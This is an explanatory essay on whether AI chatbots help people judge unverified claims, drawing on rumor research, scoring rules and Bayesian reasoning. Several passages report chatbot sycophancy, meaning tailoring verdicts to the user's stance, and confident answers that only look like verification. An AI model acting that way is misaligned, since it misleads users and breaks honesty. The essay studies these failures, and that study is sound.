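# Whether AI assistants help people judge plausible but unverified claims

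## What is a plausible but unverified claim, and what counts as judging it well?

People regularly hear factual claims that fit what they expect but that they cannot yet confirm. For example, a neighbor says the corner bakery is closing because the landlord doubled the rent. This is plausible because rents in the area have gone up and the shop has looked quiet lately. But the neighbor heard it at the bus stop, and nobody in the conversation has spoken to the baker.

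The claim is plausible, meaning it fits what the listener knows or expects before seeing specific evidence for it. A listener can express that impression as a prior, the probability they give the claim before seeing new evidence. Plausibility depends on the listener, so someone who knows that the baker owns the building will find the story odd. The claim is also unverified, because the person judging it has no adequate check yet. This varies between people too, since the baker already knows the answer. Whether the landlord doubled the rent doesn't depend on who is listening, and the claim may be true or false however well it fits. Many verified facts sound wrong at first. For example, a day on Venus lasts longer than a Venusian year. If people repeat the bakery story, it becomes a rumor, which is an unverified claim in circulation.

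Many people now take such claims to AI assistants, or chatbots, which are conversational programs built on large language models, with or without web search. About 10% of people use chatbots for news in a given week, and a third of those users ask them to assess how reliable a news source is, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). On the social network X, users can tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether it is true. *@Grok Is This True?* analyzed more than 1.5 million such requests in English, which made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots it covered, Grok and Perplexity.

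### What happens when someone asks "is this true?"

Without web search, a language model answers only from patterns it learned from an enormous body of text. In *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news*, an article from the vaccine alliance Gavi, the AI researcher Thanh Thi Nguyen warns that a model with ambiguous or insufficient information is prone to give a confident but false answer. This is partly because training data often doesn't cover current events. A chatbot with web search runs queries, retrieves some pages and summarizes them.

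If nobody has written about the bakery, neither method can check the story. The assistant can then report only that rents have risen and that small shops often close, which is why the story sounded plausible. Such an answer can look like a check without adding any evidence about the bakery itself.

A chatbot's verdict is its statement that a claim is true, false, misleading or undetermined. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 public requests to Grok from January and February 2026 to see which verdicts people receive. They recovered answers for 24,439 of the posts in their final sample. Grok judged 40.0% of these posts true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed answer on 20.0%, and declined to judge the remaining 2.1%. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred to unnamed reports or searches.

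Chatbots also hedge, using phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" that signal uncertainty without saying how much. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) convert such wording into a probability by asking what a speaker who used it would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70%. The conversion takes some interpretation, but it puts a hedged answer on the same scale as a reader's own belief.

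Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to side with the user's stated or implied view even when this makes its answers less accurate. A popular definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, is giving answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. This is hard to apply to the bakery claim, because nobody in the conversation knows the truth. Botas and colleagues use a definition that avoids this problem. They call a chatbot sycophantic when its expressed support for a claim follows the user's apparent stance more than any new evidence from the user would justify. A researcher can test for this without knowing the truth by sending the same claim once in the words of a believer and once in the words of a doubter, then comparing the answers. If the user mentions having seen the landlord's letter, the chatbot has good reason to change its answer.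 Agreement alone is not sycophancy either. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) uses the word only for agreement that compromises independent judgment, and by its definition even a correct answer can be sycophantic.

### Why lower belief is not the same as better judgment

An assistant that lowers belief in a claim has not necessarily helped, because many plausible claims are true, and so are many claims that people doubt. Wack and Warren found that 51.4% of Grok's verdicts were "true" among the 19,042 posts on which it gave a plain true or false verdict. These verdicts are not an independent measure of the truth, although a second chatbot, Perplexity, agreed with roughly four in five of them in a sample. If they are roughly right, a reader who rejected all of these posts would have been wrong about half the time.

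Wack and Warren tallied verdicts from 39 fact-checking organizations and found that only 8% were "true". But fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, and they heavily favor false ones. If an experimenter takes only false claims from their archives, participants can judge every item correctly by disbelieving everything.

Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, object to studies that test only false claims, because these cannot distinguish a person who spots falsehoods from one who believes nothing. They propose testing true and false claims together and measuring discernment, which they define as average belief in the true claims minus average belief in the false ones. When they reanalyzed seven studies, they found cases in which an intervention significantly lowered belief in false content but did not improve discernment,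 because belief in true content dropped just as much. Since people see far more true news than false, such an intervention can do more harm than good.

Efforts to fight misinformation can also make people more skeptical in general. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false information, but they also made accurate information seem less credible. The evidence on general warnings is more mixed. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), an overview of the research, describes one warning that lowered belief in both true and false headlines, and another that had no effect on ratings. A consensus statement of the American Psychological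 Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, raises the possibility that general skepticism results partly from how researchers design these studies, for instance when they show people a disproportionate share of false items.

The same discernment score can hide different kinds of error. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) illustrates this with two imaginary studies. In one, people accept 50% of the true news and 20% of the false. In the other, they accept 80% of the true and 50% of the false. Discernment is 30 points in both, but the first group mostly errs by rejecting true news and the second by accepting false news. Guay and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the effects on true and false items separately as well. When Pfänder and Altay pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants, they found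 that people told true news from false quite well, and that they doubted true news slightly more than they believed false news.

### Scoring a probability

Discernment does not measure whether a belief is as strong as it should be. For the bakery story, the best answer available today may well be to give it a 60% chance of being true and ask the baker. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If someone is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims they give a 70% chance will prove true. People can be badly calibrated. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that the meteorologist Glenn Brier tabulated in 1950, it rained only about half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more.

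Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score that now carries his name. In its usual modern form it is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability a person gives to claim $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible result. (Brier also added in the matching gap for "no rain", so his own figures run from 0 to 2.)

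Overstating your confidence worsens the score you can expect. If the evidence on the bakery supports a 60% chance that the story is true, a reader who says 60% can expect a score of 0.24. A reader who says the story is certainly true can expect a worse score, 0.40, because there is a 40% chance that it is false and the answer scores 1. Brier wrote that a forecaster who hopes to beat the system by using only zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself". The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot that gives confident verdicts on open questions.

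Suppose a reader gives each of ten plausible claims a 70% chance of being true, and six prove true. The gap is 0.3 on the six true claims and 0.7 on the four false ones, so the score is (6 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.49) ÷ 10, or 0.25. Discernment is zero because the reader believes the true and false claims equally.

Suppose the reader asks an assistant that responds to every claim with the same general caution, and the reader lowers every belief to 50%. Each gap is now 0.5, and the score is still 0.25. Since 60% of the claims are true, the reader has gone from ten points too trusting to ten points too doubtful. Even believing all ten claims at 60%, the best single number, would lower the score only to 0.24.

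An assistant that finds some evidence on each claim does much better. If the reader ends up 80% confident in the true claims and 50% confident in the false ones, the score falls to (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 10, or 0.124, and discernment rises to 30 points.

| | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims | Discernment | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.25 |
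| After general caution | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0.25 |
| After specific evidence | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 0.124 |

Both assistants lower belief in the false claims by 20 points. They would therefore look equally good in an experiment that tested only false claims, even though one helps the reader a lot and the other doesn't help at all. Average belief across all ten claims would also be misleading, because the useful assistant barely changes it (from 70% to 68%).

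Calibration alone is not enough to measure good judgment either. A reader who gives all ten claims 60% is perfectly calibrated but does not separate the true claims from the false ones. The reader with specific evidence is badly calibrated by comparison, since every claim rated 80% proves true and every claim rated 50% proves false. But those ratings are wrong only in being too cautious, and they earn a better Brier score, about half the first reader's.

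All of these measures require knowing whether a claim is true, which isn't yet known for an open claim. Researchers can wait until the facts come in, but more often they use old claims whose answers they know and their participants probably don't. Such claims are unverified for the participant, but the answers may be in the chatbot's training data, which is impossible for this morning's news. The choice of claims also changes how people themselves perform. Most of the studies that Pfänder and Altay pooled took their false items from fact-checking sites. In three papers, researchers instead collected headlines as they appeared and had people rate them shortly afterwards, which is much closer to judging a plausible, unverified claim. In those three, all from the United States, discernment was lower than average, and people erred toward believing too much.

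### Better than what?

An experiment on chatbots also needs a baseline, such as no help at all, a fact-check written by a human, or an ordinary web search. Whether a chatbot looks useful can depend on which baseline researchers choose.

Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google Search or no assistance on two topics, US crime rates and vaccine safety. People with ChatGPT learned more than people with no assistance, but not substantially more than people with Google. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, got a similar result in Britain with 1,147 participants, who rated true and false statements on subjects such as immigration and climate change. Researching a topic improved discernment compared with not researching it, with an estimated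 effect of 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine added 0.02. The uncertainty interval for the second figure runs from −0.09 to 0.13, wider than the ±0.05 range the researchers had set in advance as negligible, so a small advantage for either tool remains possible. A study that doesn't compare chatbots with search will tend to overstate how much a chatbot helps people who would otherwise have searched the web.

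In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed people political headlines with a fact-check from a language model, a fact-check from humans, or no fact-check. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve discernment, while the human ones did. When the model wrongly labeled a true headline false, people believed that headline less. This is an example of overreliance, or accepting a chatbot's answer when it is wrong.

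Human fact-checks of new claims are often unavailable when readers want them. In the data that Wack and Warren collected, Grok typically answered within a minute. Community Notes, through which volunteers on X attach corrections to posts, displayed a note on only 3.3% of the posts that users asked Grok about, and the typical note appeared more than seven hours after the first question. In those hours, readers' realistic options were to search the web, ask a chatbot, or leave the question open.

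## How do rumors arise and spread before anyone checks them?

In the spring of 1954, people in Bellingham, Washington, noticed small pits in their car windshields, and some blamed teenagers with BB guns. People in nearby towns then checked their own cars and found pits too, and the suggested causes grew to include sand fleas, cosmic rays and fallout from American hydrogen bomb tests. Within a week, people around Seattle, 145 kilometers away, were reporting damage. American Scientist's *Rumors Have Rules* (2024) uses the episode as an example of how rumors spread before the internet. The pits were real, but nobody had yet confirmed what caused them, and the fallout theory fit the news that spring.

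### Importance times ambiguity

Much of the early research on rumors comes from the Second World War. Robert Knapp, who worked on the Boston Herald's "Rumor Clinic" column, sorted 1,000 rumors from across the United States in 1942 and published his analysis two years later. He classed 66% as "wedge-driving", meaning they expressed hostility toward some group. According to one, the Russians were greasing their guns with butter sent as American aid. Another 25% expressed fears, 2% expressed wishes, and 7% fit no category. In The Harvard Crimson's *Faculty Members Edit Rumor Clinic*, Knapp estimated that the enemy had inspired only a small percentage of the rumors. He thought most came from the frustration of people who wanted to play a more active part in the war.

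The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman cite Knapp's percentages in a 1945 paper, reprinted in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). They add that the mix soon changed, and that on the eve of victory almost all rumors were about the end of the fighting. Their own rule, which they turned into a formula in a 1947 book, is that the amount of rumor $R$ depends on the importance of the subject $i$ multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence $a$:

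$$R \sim i \times a$$

Because the two factors multiply, no rumors should arise about a subject that everyone fully understands or that nobody cares about, even if the other factor is high.

The attack on Pearl Harbor was important and ambiguous. On February 20, 1942, Allport and Postman asked about 200 college students whether American losses there were greater than the government had reported, and 68% said yes. Three days later President Roosevelt denied the rumors in a broadcast. When the researchers then questioned a similar group, about two-thirds of the students who had missed the speech believed the losses were greater, compared with about 44% of those who knew of it. The students chose whether to listen, so those who trusted the government may have been more likely to hear the denial. The question also measured trust in the official figures, not accuracy.

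Later studies support the idea that uncertainty helps rumors spread. *Rumors during organizational change* (Bordia and DiFonzo, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a rumor about stolen examination papers at a girls' school. They then interrupted some classes and led a girl out without explanation, and the rumor spread at nearly twice the rate among the students who saw this. Bordia and DiFonzo also surveyed employees four times while a company halved the staff of one division. Employees passed on a larger share of the rumors they heard the more anxious and uncertain they were.

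The evidence on importance is less consistent. Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, cite two older studies in which people spread the least important rumors more. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, in the encyclopedia article *Rumor*, accepts that both factors matter but notes that nobody has demonstrated the exact relationship in the formula.

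### What retelling does to a story

Allport and Postman also studied how a story changes as people pass it on. They projected a picture, and someone described about twenty of its details to a volunteer who could not see it. The volunteer repeated the description to a second person, who told a third, and so on through six or seven people. Listeners could not ask questions. More than forty groups took part, including students, soldiers and police officers.

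The stories became shorter, which Allport and Postman called leveling. In 11 of the experiments, about 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, most of them early on. The few that remained became more prominent, which they called sharpening. The stories also changed to fit the tellers' habits, interests and expectations, which Allport and Postman called assimilation. A drugstore in the middle of a block moved to the corner, where Americans expected a drugstore to be. A Red Cross truck loaded with explosives became a truck carrying medical supplies. One picture showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man, and in over half of the experiments with that picture, the final version put the razor in the Black man's hand.

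These changes made the stories less accurate but more plausible, because details that fit expectations survived and awkward ones dropped out or changed. Someone who hears only the last version cannot tell this has happened, and may take the story's fit with what they know as a sign that it is true, when retelling has produced part of that fit.

Allport and Postman concluded that rumor is "never under any circumstances a valid guide for belief or conduct". Their experiments don't justify a claim that strong, because every chain of retellings began with an accurate description, so the story could only become less accurate. Allport and Postman also doubted whether a report that people can check against a newspaper or the radio is still a rumor, which comes close to making rumors unreliable by definition.

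They listed five differences between their experiment and ordinary life. They expected four of these, including the instruction to be accurate and the short delay between hearing and telling, to make the laboratory stories more accurate than real rumors. The exception was the ban on questions, because in ordinary life a listener can question the person telling the story.

### Rumor as improvised news

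According to Shibutani, rumors arise through discussion when people want more news than official sources provide. People pool what they know, interpret it in light of what they take for granted, and settle on the account that seems most plausible. For example, German soldiers who invaded Belgium in the First World War did not expect resistance and were shocked by the Belgian army's guerrilla tactics. Rumors spread among them that Catholic priests were inciting civilians to murder and that church towers held machine guns. The soldiers interpreted events through what they had learned about French irregular fighters in the war of 1870.

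Shibutani cites several field studies that conflict with the retelling experiments. Theodore Caplow found that many reports among American soldiers in the South Pacific became more accurate as they spread. The soldiers tried to check what they heard, dropped details that officials denied, and stopped listening to people who had proved unreliable. The researchers who planted the rumor at the girls' school found no distortion in it. Peterson and Gist found that rumors about the murder of a 15-year-old girl gained details instead of losing them.

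In both accounts, rumors become more plausible as they spread. Allport and Postman attribute this to memory and expectation, while Shibutani describes people challenging details that don't fit and adding others that make the story more convincing. But discussion improves accuracy only if somebody brings in outside information. Without it, a group can settle on a convincing but false story, as the German soldiers did. Shibutani also thought that people judge reports critically when excitement is mild, but that in a catastrophe or a mob they act on reports they would otherwise question.

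### When do groups get closer to the truth?

The psychologists Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia, who studied when rumors become accurate, found that most workplace rumors are 95% accurate, according to RIT's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them*. The figure comes from surveys of employees and interviews with public relations professionals about rumors they had experienced. People may remember a rumor better if it came true, so 95% is probably too high for workplace rumors in general. Their *Corporate rumor activity, belief and accuracy*, a survey of senior communications executives, found that more rumor activity was associated with more accurate rumors, but it also relied on the executives' own accounts.

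DiFonzo's encyclopedia article *Rumors* reports that rumors tend to be accurate in established workplace grapevines and false in natural disasters. Accuracy depends heavily on whether people can check a rumor, as soldiers in one wartime study could by asking their officers. When people passed rumors along a chain in a laboratory, the rumors stayed more accurate if each teller and listener could discuss them. People who want to find out the facts also improve a rumor's accuracy more than people who want to please a listener or feel good about themselves. Bordia and DiFonzo describe business students who were more willing to spread a rumor that their school would rise in the rankings than a rumor that it would fall.

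Discussion can also entrench a mistake. DiFonzo cites a study of prison inmates in which rumors about who was informing on the others circulated until the group reached a consensus, after which the inmates demanded conformity. He says in Time's *Q&A* that active discussion favors accuracy when people have diverse opinions, but not when they are like-minded.

### Do false stories spread faster?

Social media let researchers follow thousands of rumors at once. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, traced about 126,000 rumor cascades that spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017 and involved about 3 million people. A cascade is an original tweet and its unbroken chain of retweets. To know which stories were true, the researchers started from six fact-checking sites, found Twitter replies that linked to them, and traced each reply back to the tweet that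 prompted it.

True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the largest 1% of retweet chains for false stories routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after researchers adjusted for differences between the accounts that posted them. Bots sped up true and false stories about equally, so they did not explain the gap.

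Vosoughi and colleagues suggest novelty as one reason. They compared the topics of each rumor with those of tweets that users had seen in the previous 60 days, and found that the false rumors were more novel than the true ones. This is compatible with the finding that rumors drift toward what people expect, because novelty here means a difference from a user's recent reading. A claim can be new to someone and still fit what they already believe, as a report that a politician they dislike has taken a bribe might.

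Fact-checkers had covered all of these stories, which makes them unusual. The researchers had three students check another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organization had covered, and the results were nearly identical. But the students labeled stories using simple web searches, so this sample is also of little use for understanding claims that nobody can settle yet. *Rumor Cascades*, an earlier study of Facebook by Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues (2014), found the opposite on one measure, with true rumors receiving more shares per rumor than false ones. It found little difference in how deep the chains ran. Vosoughi and colleagues acknowledge these results but consider the evidence less definitive because the sample was smaller and older.

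A later reanalysis changed how researchers interpret the Twitter result. Vosoughi and colleagues had reported that false stories reached more people than true ones and spread through longer chains. But stories that reach more people usually have longer chains anyway. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) compared true and false stories that had reached the same number of people, and the difference in pattern disappeared. For example, a true story and a false one that had each reached 100 people could not be told apart by how they had spread (Stanford News, 2021).

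The remaining difference is that false stories were more infectious, meaning that each person who saw one was more likely to share it. A small difference in infectiousness can have a large effect on cascade size. In a simple model where each post leads on average to $r$ further posts, with $r$ below 1, the average cascade contains $1/(1-r)$ posts. Raising $r$ from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the average size from 5 posts to 10. The finding about size still holds after the reanalysis, but a long chain of shares is not a separate warning sign that a story is false.

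### What can people learn while a rumor is still open?

Zubiaga and colleagues came closer to studying claims as people first see them, before anyone has checked them. They collected tweets during nine news events in 2014 and 2015, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting in Paris, while journalists followed the stories as they developed. Fans lined up outside a Toronto venue because of a false rumor that the singer Prince was about to give an unannounced concert there. Another rumor, that a museum in Bern would accept a collection of modernist art kept by the son of a Nazi-era dealer, was true.

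The researchers analyzed 330 conversations containing 4,842 tweets. Of the conversations, 159 were about rumors that proved true, 68 about rumors that proved false, and 103 about rumors that remained unverified. About 70% of the conversations about resolved rumors concerned true ones, so a reader who rejected every rumor would usually have been wrong. The proportion could be quite different for other kinds of news. Researchers who monitored claims about US elections wrote in *Rumors Have Rules* (Issues in Science and Technology) that they had returned to the word "rumor" partly because "misinformation" was often an inaccurate label for such claims.

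While a rumor was unresolved, users tended to support it whether or not it later proved true, even though the researchers counted requests for more information as denials. Denials outnumbered supporting tweets only for false rumors, and only after someone had debunked them. Tweets supporting an unresolved rumor also received by far the most retweets, mostly within the first twenty minutes. Among these early tweets, those about true rumors received more retweets than those about false ones, the opposite of what Vosoughi and colleagues found. Nine events are too few to overturn that larger study, but they show that false stories do not always spread more than true ones.

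Apparent evidence was little help in telling true rumors from false ones. Before a rumor was resolved, most tweets discussing it offered some support, such as a link, a picture or a quotation, and they did so about as often for false rumors as for true ones. The accounts with the most followers relative to the number they followed, mainly news organizations, tended to support rumors with certainty and quote a source, including for rumors that later proved false. An early search can therefore return several confident reports, none of which verified the claim.

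Many people realize that they need help judging a rumor. *Rumor, Trust and Civil Society* observes that people often pass one on as a question, hoping that someone else can corroborate it. In Zubiaga and colleagues' data, the typical true rumor was settled in about two hours and the typical false one in more than fourteen. If a rumor about a breaking event is still unconfirmed the next day, the delay is therefore evidence against it, but only weak evidence, because the researchers could find the tweet that settled the matter for only 129 of the 227 resolved cases. Another 103 rumors stayed unresolved, so readers had no later report to correct their first guess.

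## How do people judge whether an unchecked claim is plausible?

When no report confirms or refutes a rumor, people have to judge it by how well it fits what they already know. In *A Model of Plausibility*, Connell and Keane (2006) propose that a story is plausible if several separate pieces of knowledge support it, if the explanation connecting its events is simple, and if the listener doesn't have to invent anything to make it work. For example, "The balloon landed on the pin and burst" sounds plausible because people know that sharp objects burst balloons. "The balloon landed on the pin and melted" sounds less plausible because the listener has to suppose that the pin was extremely hot.

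Connell and Keane turned this idea into a computer program. It searches a store of general knowledge for ways to connect two short sentences, then scores their plausibility from 0 to 10. More connections raise the score. Long connections lower it, as do connections that assume something the sentences don't mention. For example, four three-step connections together score 7.1 if none of them needs such an assumption. Three score 6.5, or 6.1 if one of them needs an assumption.

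The researchers compared the program's scores with the average ratings people gave the same stories. One set began "The waitress dropped the cup":

| Second sentence | People's rating | Program's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The cup smashed. | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| The cup was delicate. | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| The cup glistened. | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| The cup floated. | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Across 60 pairs of sentences, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.78. Pairs in which the first event caused the second scored highest in both sets. But the events were invented, so the ratings did not measure truth. They show what makes a story sound right, and a false story can have the same qualities.

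Lombardi, Nussbaum and Sinatra (2016), in *Plausibility Judgments in Conceptual Change and Epistemic Cognition*, think this model leaves out too much, including emotions and motives. They add the credibility of the source and mental shortcuts, such as relying on whatever comes to mind easily. Someone who has just lived through several blizzards, for example, may find global warming less plausible. (Repetition can also make a claim feel right, because familiar claims are easier to read.) Lombardi and colleagues think people usually make these judgments automatically. In reading experiments, for instance, people slow down at implausible phrases. People can also reconsider a judgment deliberately, especially when they compare the evidence for rival explanations.

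Lombardi and colleagues point out that two competing explanations can both be highly plausible, but they cannot both be highly probable. For example, it is plausible that oil companies caused the increase in Oklahoma's earthquakes by injecting wastewater underground, and also plausible that the increase was natural. Similarly, the bakery might be closing mainly because of the rent, because the baker wants to retire, or because sales have dropped. A listener who considers each explanation separately might give each a 60% chance of being the main reason, which adds up to 180%. To get from plausibility to a usable prior, people have to consider the alternatives together.

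### Why it makes sense to use a prior

Relying on what you already know is not a bias in itself. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, requires a prior. It is easiest to apply using odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(\text{not }C\mid E)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \text{not }C)}$$

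Here $C$ is the claim and $E$ is the new evidence. The last fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a sign appears in the bakery window saying that the shop is taking no orders for next month. The baker may be going on vacation, but assume the sign is three times as likely to appear if the bakery is closing as if it isn't. A neighbor who already gave the closure a 70% chance starts with odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying by three gives 21 to 3, or 87.5%. A second neighbor, who recently saw the baker take delivery of a new oven, gave the closure only a 10% chance. Tripling her odds of 1 to 9 gives 3 to 9, or 25%.

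Both neighbors responded correctly to the sign, yet the gap between them grew slightly, from 60 points to 62.5. So when two people remain far apart after seeing the same evidence, this doesn't prove that either is reasoning badly.

By the same rule, the first neighbor should stay at 70% if a chatbot tells her that local rents have risen, because she already took that into account.

### Why a detailed story sounds likelier

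The bakery rumor contains two claims, that the shop is closing and that the landlord doubled the rent. Both together cannot be more probable than the closure alone, because the shop could close for another reason. But the full story sounds more plausible because it includes a cause.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how strong this effect can be. They described a fictional woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Psychologists call this error the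 conjunction fallacy.

The students may have misunderstood the question, taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman reworded it as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Students may also have taken "probable" to mean something like "plausible", which would make their answer reasonable. When the researchers instead asked which statement students would bet on to win $10, the error rate fell to 56%. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on a version of the question that used ratings. Misunderstanding may therefore explain some of the original 85% error rate, but probably not all of it.

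The experiments on forecasts are closer to judging a rumor, because nobody knew the answers yet. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. Their average estimate was 2.2%. A second group gave 3.1% for such a flood caused by an earthquake in California, even though that flood would also count as one in North America. Professional forecasters did no better. One group gave a 0.14% chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983, while another gave 0.47% for a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could have read the shorter one as excluding the earthquake or the invasion.

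An added cause does most to make a story seem likely when it is a reasonable explanation that people wouldn't have thought of themselves, as many rumors provide. One way to counter this effect is to ask how likely each part of the story is separately. Asking about numbers of cases instead of probabilities also helps. Tversky and Kahneman found far fewer errors when they asked how many men out of 100 had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one.

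Details can still be evidence about the person telling the story. A neighbor who knows the exact new rent may have spoken to the baker, which is a good reason to take the claim about the closure more seriously. But people who make up or embellish a story can add details too.

### When a source agrees with you

People often have to judge a claim and its source at the same time. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) show mathematically that someone unsure of a source's quality should trust it more when its reports match what they already expected.

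For example, suppose a new source is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). It reports that a claim is true, and you had given that claim a 70% chance of being true. A good source would say "true" 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), and a useless one 50% of the time. The chance that the source is good therefore rises from 50% to about 57%. If it had said "false", the chance would have dropped to about 40%.

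Trusting a source more because it agrees with you is sound reasoning if your prior is sound. Your belief in the claim should also rise, from 70% to about 84%, which already accounts for your doubts about the source. It would be a mistake to count the same agreement again and raise your belief to 86% because the source now seems more reliable. The error is small for a single claim, but if your expectations about a subject are wrong, you can come to place a lot of undeserved trust in a source that keeps repeating them.

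Sources can also exploit this way of judging them. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, media companies slant their reports toward what customers already believe in order to seem reliable, even though this can leave everyone worse off. They slant their reports less when customers get independent evidence about what happened. People usually have no such evidence for an unverified claim, so they cannot tell an accurate source from one that tells them what they expect to hear.

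### Motivated or inattentive?

Psychologists disagree about why people accept false claims that suit their politics. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people often reason in ways that protect their standing in a group. One person's opinion about gun laws has almost no effect on those laws, but that person can lose friends for holding the wrong opinion. If Kahan is right, people who are good at reasoning may simply be better at defending what their side believes.

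In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) showed about 1,100 Americans the results of an invented experiment. In one version, 223 patients who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the people who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream can seem to work because 223 is the largest number. Participants who were good with numbers were more likely to interpret the results correctly. The researchers also presented the same figures as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In that version, skill with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer suited the participant's politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives were further apart than the least numerate. This result may not be robust, however. Stagnaro,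 Tappin and Rand (2023) later reported *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*.

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand think people misjudge claims mainly because they don't stop to think. In *Lazy, not biased* (2019), they asked 3,446 people to judge true and false news headlines and to solve puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. People who did well on the puzzles were better at telling true headlines from false ones, including headlines that favored their own party. In *Fake news, fast and slow* (2020), Bago, Rand and Pennycook had people judge headlines first in a hurry, while also remembering a pattern, and then again with no time limit. Thinking longer lowered belief in false headlines and left belief in true ones about the same, whichever party the headlines favored.

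These results may not carry over to plausible claims. In the 2019 study, more reflective people gave lower ratings to implausible headlines, which were mostly false, and higher ratings to plausible ones, which were mostly true. This suggests that they made better use of what they knew about the world. Such knowledge helps people reject absurd headlines, but it may not help them reject a false claim that fits the facts, and careful readers might even believe such a claim more than careless readers would.

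Differences in priors could explain the results on both sides. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that many experiments cannot separate what people want to be true from what they already believed. Someone with good reason to think that gun bans don't reduce crime will be surprised by a table that seems to show that they do, and it is sensible to check surprising results more carefully. People who are good with numbers will then find the mistake more often. Similarly, people who do well on the puzzles may know more about politics, and so have better priors about the headlines.

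An experiment in the economist Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2024) gets around this problem. Participants answered factual questions on political topics with a number that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They were then told that the truth was higher or lower than their guess. This message came from a source that either always told the truth or always lied, and they had to say which. Since participants considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely, neither message should have seemed more trustworthy, but people put more trust in messages that favored their own party. This suggests that motivated reasoning is real, at least on political topics, although the experiment didn't measure how much of ordinary disagreement it causes. There is less reason to expect it with a rumor about a bakery, unless the listener already dislikes someone involved, such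 as the landlord.

### How an expectation gets into the question

People can search for evidence in a one-sided way without wanting a particular answer. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is a "positive test strategy", which means looking at cases where you expect to find what your hypothesis predicts. For example, if you suspect that a particular landlord is driving out shops, you check what happened to that landlord's tenants.

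This is often a good way to test an idea, and it can prove you wrong, for example if all of the tenants are still in business. But if half of them have closed, you might take this as confirmation, even though half of the shops owned by other landlords may have closed too. To find out, you would have to check those other shops, where your hypothesis doesn't predict closures.

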